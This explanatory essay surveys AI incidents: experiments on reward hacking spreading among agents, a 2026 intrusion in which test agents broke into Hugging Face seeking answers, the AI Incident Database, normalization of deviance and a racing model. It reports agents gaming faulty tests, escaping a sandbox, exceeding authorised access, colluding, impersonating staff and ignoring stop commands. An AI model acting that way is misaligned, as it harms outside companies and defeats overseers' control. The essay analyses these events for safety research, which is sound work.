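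All these tests involve one agent at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. It could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code to fit the faulty test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Rejecting the cheats helped but did not stop the cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

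A teammate's cheat shows an agent a method that works and suggests that nobody minds cheating. That suggestion can increase cheating even when the agent isn't shown a method. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that weren't told this. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

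The 94% is not a forecast for ordinary work, because honest code always failed in these experiments and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The results also varied with the problem. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others, but when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Still, the experiments show that testing a single agent can badly underestimate how much agents will cheat in a group.

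### The Hugging Face intrusion

A much more serious case had already occurred in July 2026, when a group of agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited but could have been much worse if the target had been a hospital or a power grid.

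In OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never planned to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents seldom gave up. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they exchanged messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were from the unsolved group. AISI had seen something similar on a smaller scale, when a model given an accidentally impossible task tried to get into the institute's own systems.

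The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. None of this raised their scores. Most of the agents already had the right answers, which they had also got by cheating. But they had read that the published version of ExploitGym checks how a model found its answer, and they kept looking for a way to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

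Some of the agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning but put the goal first. A second hesitated until another agent told it to go ahead, then treated that message as authorisation, much as Vaid's agents treated an accepted cheat as permission. Others refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

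OpenAI calls the cheating behind the intrusion "reward hacking" and uses the 2016 boat race as an example. The company describes the intrusion as a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, saying that without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Many others had been using the phrase "warning shot" since July. The intrusion comes much closer to Hubinger's definition than the boat race does because it harmed a real company, although the main model was still being tested and had not been deployed.

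### The sceptics' replies

OpenAI had lowered the safeguards, which is one reason to discount the incident. The agents ran without many of the protections that customers' versions have, and without the monitoring that OpenAI applied to much of its other internal work. In later tests, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure, although the company by then knew what to look for. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's agent will attack someone, but a better guide to the risk inside AI companies, which have the most capable models first and need to test them with some protections off.

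Others see a failure of security and management. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) that the "so-called rogue agents" "do what they are programmed to do" and that OpenAI should replace its management. He has a strong case about responsibility, but nobody programmed the agents to attack Hugging Face. If he means that their training had rewarded similar conduct, OpenAI's own investigation supports him. It found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had then reinforced it, much as training reinforced the wrong behavior in the boat race. We still need to know why the agents tried to get out, which weak security does not explain.

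In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's July disclosure "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". An AI company can benefit from a reputation for alarmingly powerful models, and a warning "for the world" draws some attention away from its own mistakes. Still, Hugging Face reported the attack before it knew who was behind it, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. Hutchins's complaint is a good reason to distrust OpenAI's tone, but not to doubt that the intrusion happened.

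### How far the early lists were right

The early lists described the mechanism correctly, and in 2020 Krakovna and colleagues made a more specific prediction. They argued that the designers of a traffic-management system might wrongly assume its infrastructure had no security vulnerabilities, and that a sufficiently clever agent could find and exploit them. Six years later, OpenAI's agents exploited vulnerabilities in much the same way, first in the company's test environment and then at Hugging Face.

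The boat race and the intrusion are less alike than OpenAI's illustration suggests. The boat was rewarded on every lap, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face received no reward. METR points out that a model under evaluation isn't rewarded for its score. It cheats out of a habit it learned in training, where cheating was rewarded. Closing a loophole removes one opportunity to cheat but leaves the habit in place, so the problem is harder than even 50 loopholes would suggest.

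Examples like the boat race and the Lego blocks also could not show whether an agent that understood its designers would behave better. Clark and Amodei hoped that common sense would help, and in 2020 it was still reasonable to expect the problem to fade as systems acquired it. Models now have enough common sense to say what the user wanted, but they sometimes cheat anyway.

The lists also gave no reason to expect more capable models to cheat more often, and AISI's results suggest that they do not. But as AISI notes, the damage can grow even if the rate stays the same. The agent in the boat race only wasted time because all it could do was steer a boat, while agents that could write and run code reached another company's servers.

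## The AI Incident Database and how incidents come to seem normal

Tay, Sydney and the boat race became famous partly because they make good stories. A catalogue that includes duller failures should give a better idea of what goes wrong with AI, and the researcher Sean McGregor began building one, the AI Incident Database (AIID), in 2018. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), McGregor argued that aviation became safer by collecting its failures in databases, while companies that use AI have no shared record of theirs and "repeatedly make the same mistakes". The AIID was McGregor's attempt to create that record, modelled on aviation's databases and on the public lists of software flaws long kept in computer security.

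Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and the AIID encourages people to do so even when they doubt that an event qualifies. Editors then decide whether the report describes a new incident, adds to an old one or doesn't belong in the database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) credits 96 named submitters with more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 sites. The database held 77 incidents in its early days, according to The Batch's *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*. By mid-November 2026 the highest incident number in the AIID was 1828. The total count may be somewhat lower, because editors retire an incident's number when they merge duplicates.

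### What gets in

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules for what counts as an incident. It must be a specific event in which an AI system helped to cause harm, or near harm, to someone or something, and at least one adequate source must describe it. Editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

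The database counts an event as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. An event qualifies if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The database therefore leaves out most cases in which a built-in safeguard worked.

Editors also normally exclude errors that stay inside testing. The boat race, Incident 65, is an early entry that predates the current guide and would not be admitted under that rule today. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face also began in a test, but it clearly qualifies because it reached another company's systems.

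The database's entries for the famous cases correspond only loosely to separate events. The AIID's *Incident 6* covers Tay, with 28 reports and Microsoft's apology as the response. Sydney has two entries. *Incident 477* covers its invented facts and imitation of emotions in long conversations, and *Incident 503* covers its threats, though one news story appears under both. The intrusion has a single entry, *Incident 1604*, which includes a Reuters report that the agents also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs. That entry lists fewer than half as many reports as Tay's, at 12, although Tay clearly did not do more damage.

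An entry can also preserve a mistake. One classification attached to Incident 6 lists Tay's data as "Twitter users' input", which repeats the popular story that trolls taught the bot and leaves out its older training text. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that the database records public allegations without determining whether each one is true.

### Why the counts are not rates

An event usually has to become a news story before it can enter the AIID, so the rising incident numbers don't reliably measure danger. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an independent study of how people assign responsibility for AI harms, notes that the AIID and the other leading database both rely mainly on news and trade media. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reports to be overrepresented, and harms inside private organisations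 to be underrepresented.

The editors' interests also affect which incidents the AIID records. It added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of faked videos around an election there had prompted a search back through older local coverage, so the count overstates Kosovo's share of the world's AI incidents in that period.

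Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate, because nobody counts the times when nothing went wrong. The lists of specification gaming have the same problem. The apparent trend also depends on what incidents are compared with. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI news. In its data, media coverage of incidents has recently grown but has fallen as a share of all AI news. The amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used, so the falling share does not show that AI has become safer. In early December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than ten times the AIID's highest number, because it collects and sorts news automatically and also includes events that might have led to harm.

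Near misses are especially hard to study this way. In one set of 100 classified incidents, the AIID counted 41 in which the system caused harm, 15 near misses and 44 unclear cases. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, written after seven years of such work, suggests partial remedies but predicts that new technologies will keep creating new ambiguities.

Aviation does better than AI because airlines and crews report their own mistakes. McGregor concedes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that the hoped-for network of companies and governments sharing AI incidents has not appeared. A company's honest account of a harm would help a claimant's lawyer, so the people who know most about a failure have a strong reason not to write it down. McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, which are politically easier to collect.

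The record contains useful warnings of misalignment, but not many. Of the 148 new entries, Atherton puts 27 under scams and impersonation, the largest group, and only 11 under AI agents and cybersecurity. Some of those 11 are attacks by people using AI. Others are more relevant to misalignment, such as a report that an agent tried to delete the emails of Meta's director of AI alignment despite her commands to stop.

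### Normalization of deviance

A record of incidents helps only if people treat them as problems. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how people can stop doing so. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas inside the shuttle's booster rockets. The design assumed the seals would not be damaged, but engineers found damage after a flight in 1981. They investigated and concluded that the seals had enough safety margin, so flights continued. When the damage recurred, the engineers compared it with what earlier flights had survived, and they came to consider a wider range of damage normal. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working, and managers overruled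 them.

Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. On her account, most of the people involved followed their organisation's procedures, which led them step by step to accept something the original design had ruled out. They were not breaking rules or knowingly risking lives.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested part of this idea in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants' ratings of the lucky manager were much closer to their ratings of the successful one than to those of the one who failed. In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on when a storm was forecast. Those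 who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive on, although the odds of damage were the same.

Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that a near miss can also make people more careful. People are more likely to take precautions if they see it as a disaster that almost happened, whereas seeing it as a disaster that did not happen reassures them.

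These results apply only partly to AI. Participants in the rover experiment knew the odds, so earlier luck gave them no new information. Nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe, so a harmless incident can be a good reason to worry a little less if it was harmless because the system was weak or a safeguard worked. If luck or an alert outsider prevented the harm, worrying less repeats the participants' mistake. The experiments also tested individuals making imaginary decisions, so they cannot show how a company competing to ship a product will behave.

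### Grok repeats part of Tay's failure

The clearest repetition of an earlier incident came in July 2025, when Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler on X (formerly Twitter). The AIID's *Incident 1146* records that it also endorsed violence resembling the Holocaust. Just before this, xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). *xAI apologizes for Grok’s antisemitic and violent posts* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the company blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had made Grok copy the tone and content of posts on X.

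If xAI's account is right, Grok repeated the hatred of a social network's users on that same network, as Tay had nine years earlier. Microsoft had failed to anticipate the command that users gave Tay to make it post slurs, but xAI had deliberately loosened Grok's restraints. Tay was the sixth entry in McGregor's database and one of the best-known AI failures, so ignorance of past incidents is unlikely to explain xAI's decision.

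The consequences were mild. X deleted some of the posts, and xAI apologised and announced new content filters. Within a week of the posts, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. The posts did not stop the contract, but officials had presumably been negotiating it for some time, so the announcement does not show that they thought the posts acceptable.

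### The signs OpenAI missed

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion. It admits in its technical report that its agents had shown early signs of the problem from May 2026, and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of these signs before cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI also acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the signs could have prompted an earlier response.

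This resembles the Challenger story, but "structural secrecy", a term from Vaughan's book, describes it better than "normalization of deviance". Structural secrecy means that the way an organisation divides its work can hide a danger from the people who make the decisions. The shuttle engineers knew about the damaged seals and came to accept them, whereas leaders who do not understand a sign have not accepted it.

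*The New York Times* later reported a situation closer to that of the overruled engineers. According to the opening of its story, preserved in the AIID's entry, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the intrusion to say that the company was not doing enough about security, and the executives ignored them. Still, executives at a large company receive many warnings, and an outsider cannot tell how many of the others were followed by no harm. Atherton and McGregor caution their editors against hindsight bias, the tendency to think a risk was obvious all along once the harm is known, and the same caution applies here.

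### What changed after July 2026

The intrusion suggests that AI incidents don't always come to seem normal. At first some thought it would pass as Tay and Sydney had, and in late July Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* judged that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the intrusion's implications. But the response soon went further than anything that had followed the two chatbots.

Executives at other AI companies demanded details, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI promised and later published a technical report. Other laboratories searched their own records and disclosed incidents. By late August, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) listed cases involving models from Meta and Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and an investigation by the state of Alabama. The OECD reported in a headline on 19 August that OpenAI was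 slowing its AI development after the attack. OODA Loop's *What Happened* mentions that OpenAI also delayed its Astra model, but argues that the company still "doesn't get it". On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development.

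Tay and Sydney had led to an apology, shorter conversations and blander chatbots, but no leading company had slowed down because of them.

The intrusion may not have caused everything that came after it. The link is strongest for OpenAI's own delays, since the company had to secure the systems its agents had broken out of, though a pause for repairs need not reflect a new view of the long-term danger. The link to the other laboratories' disclosures is also strong, because they had a new and specific thing to look for. The link is weakest for the letter, which came only a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Organising 1,100 signatures usually takes longer, and the letter's subject, the automation of AI research, was already a concern well before July. The intrusion may have persuaded people to sign a letter that was already being prepared, but only a record of when they signed could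 show that.

The response did not stop similar incidents either. In late October, three months after the Hugging Face incident, a test again affected an outsider. Agents operated by Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models for safety, tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. In its report, which the AIID includes, Epoch says that the first of three events happened without its approval or any notice from Trajectory.

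Epoch published a report, and the AIID gave it an entry, so people were not yet treating such events as routine. If they ever do, the database may be a poor way to detect the change, because journalists would write fewer stories about agents escaping from tests and editors would have fewer reports to enter. The count could then fall while the incidents continued.

### Whether a warning can slow a race

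Even people who take a warning seriously may carry on if they think a rival will. Tan (2026) argues this in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, using a model of two players racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can). In the model, the winner takes nearly everything, but a disaster would hurt both equally, whoever caused it.

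A simplified version shows how the argument works. Let *V* be the value of winning, *D* the cost of a disaster to each player and *q* the probability that deploying the system causes one. A player who deploys first can expect

(1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*.

A player who waits while the rival deploys gets no prize but bears the same risk, and can expect

−*qD*.

Deploying first is worth (1 − *q*)*V* more than waiting. This difference does not depend on the size of the disaster, *D*, so *D* cannot affect the choice. Suppose that *V* is 100, *D* is 2,000 and *q* is 10%. Deploying first is then worth −110 and waiting is worth −200. Both players would be better off if nobody deployed, yet each has a reason to go first. If a warning shot persuaded them that a disaster would be ten times as bad, the advantage of going first would still be 90. Tan concludes that disasters short of extinction will not deter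 the race.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the rival will deploy anyway. If each player expects the other to hold back, holding back is worth 0 instead of −200, and the size of the disaster matters again. Deploying first is worth 40 when *D* is 500, so each player would be tempted to deploy, but it is worth −110 when *D* is 2,000, so neither would. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that reaches this result for players who have not yet started to race. A warning shot could therefore make restraint stable, but only if it also convinced each side that the other would hold back.

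OpenAI's delay of Astra does not refute Tan, because a company can postpone one model without giving up the whole prize. The assumption that the runner-up gets almost nothing fits today's market poorly, since several companies sell competing models, but it may fit better if one of them gets far enough ahead.

Tan's claim concerns warning shots that don't change the incentives of the race. A government could respond to a warning shot by changing them, either making the winner share the prize or making whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the damage. In the two-player model, liability removes the incentive to deploy recklessly once it reaches 2*D*, the combined loss of both players. But McGregor blames the threat of liability for companies' reluctance to record their failures, so a liability law that made companies more careful could also leave outsiders with fewer recorded incidents to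 learn from.
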